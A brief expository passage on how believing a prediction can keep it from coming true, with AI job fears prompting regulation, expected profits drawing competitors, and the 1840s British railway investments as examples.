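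Believing a prediction can also make it less likely to come true. Frightening predictions about jobs may lead a government to restrict AI before it replaces anyone. Belief in huge profits can attract so many competitors that nobody earns them, even if the technology does what its developers promised. In the 1840s, British investors paid for thousands of miles of railway that stayed in use for generations, but many lost their money.
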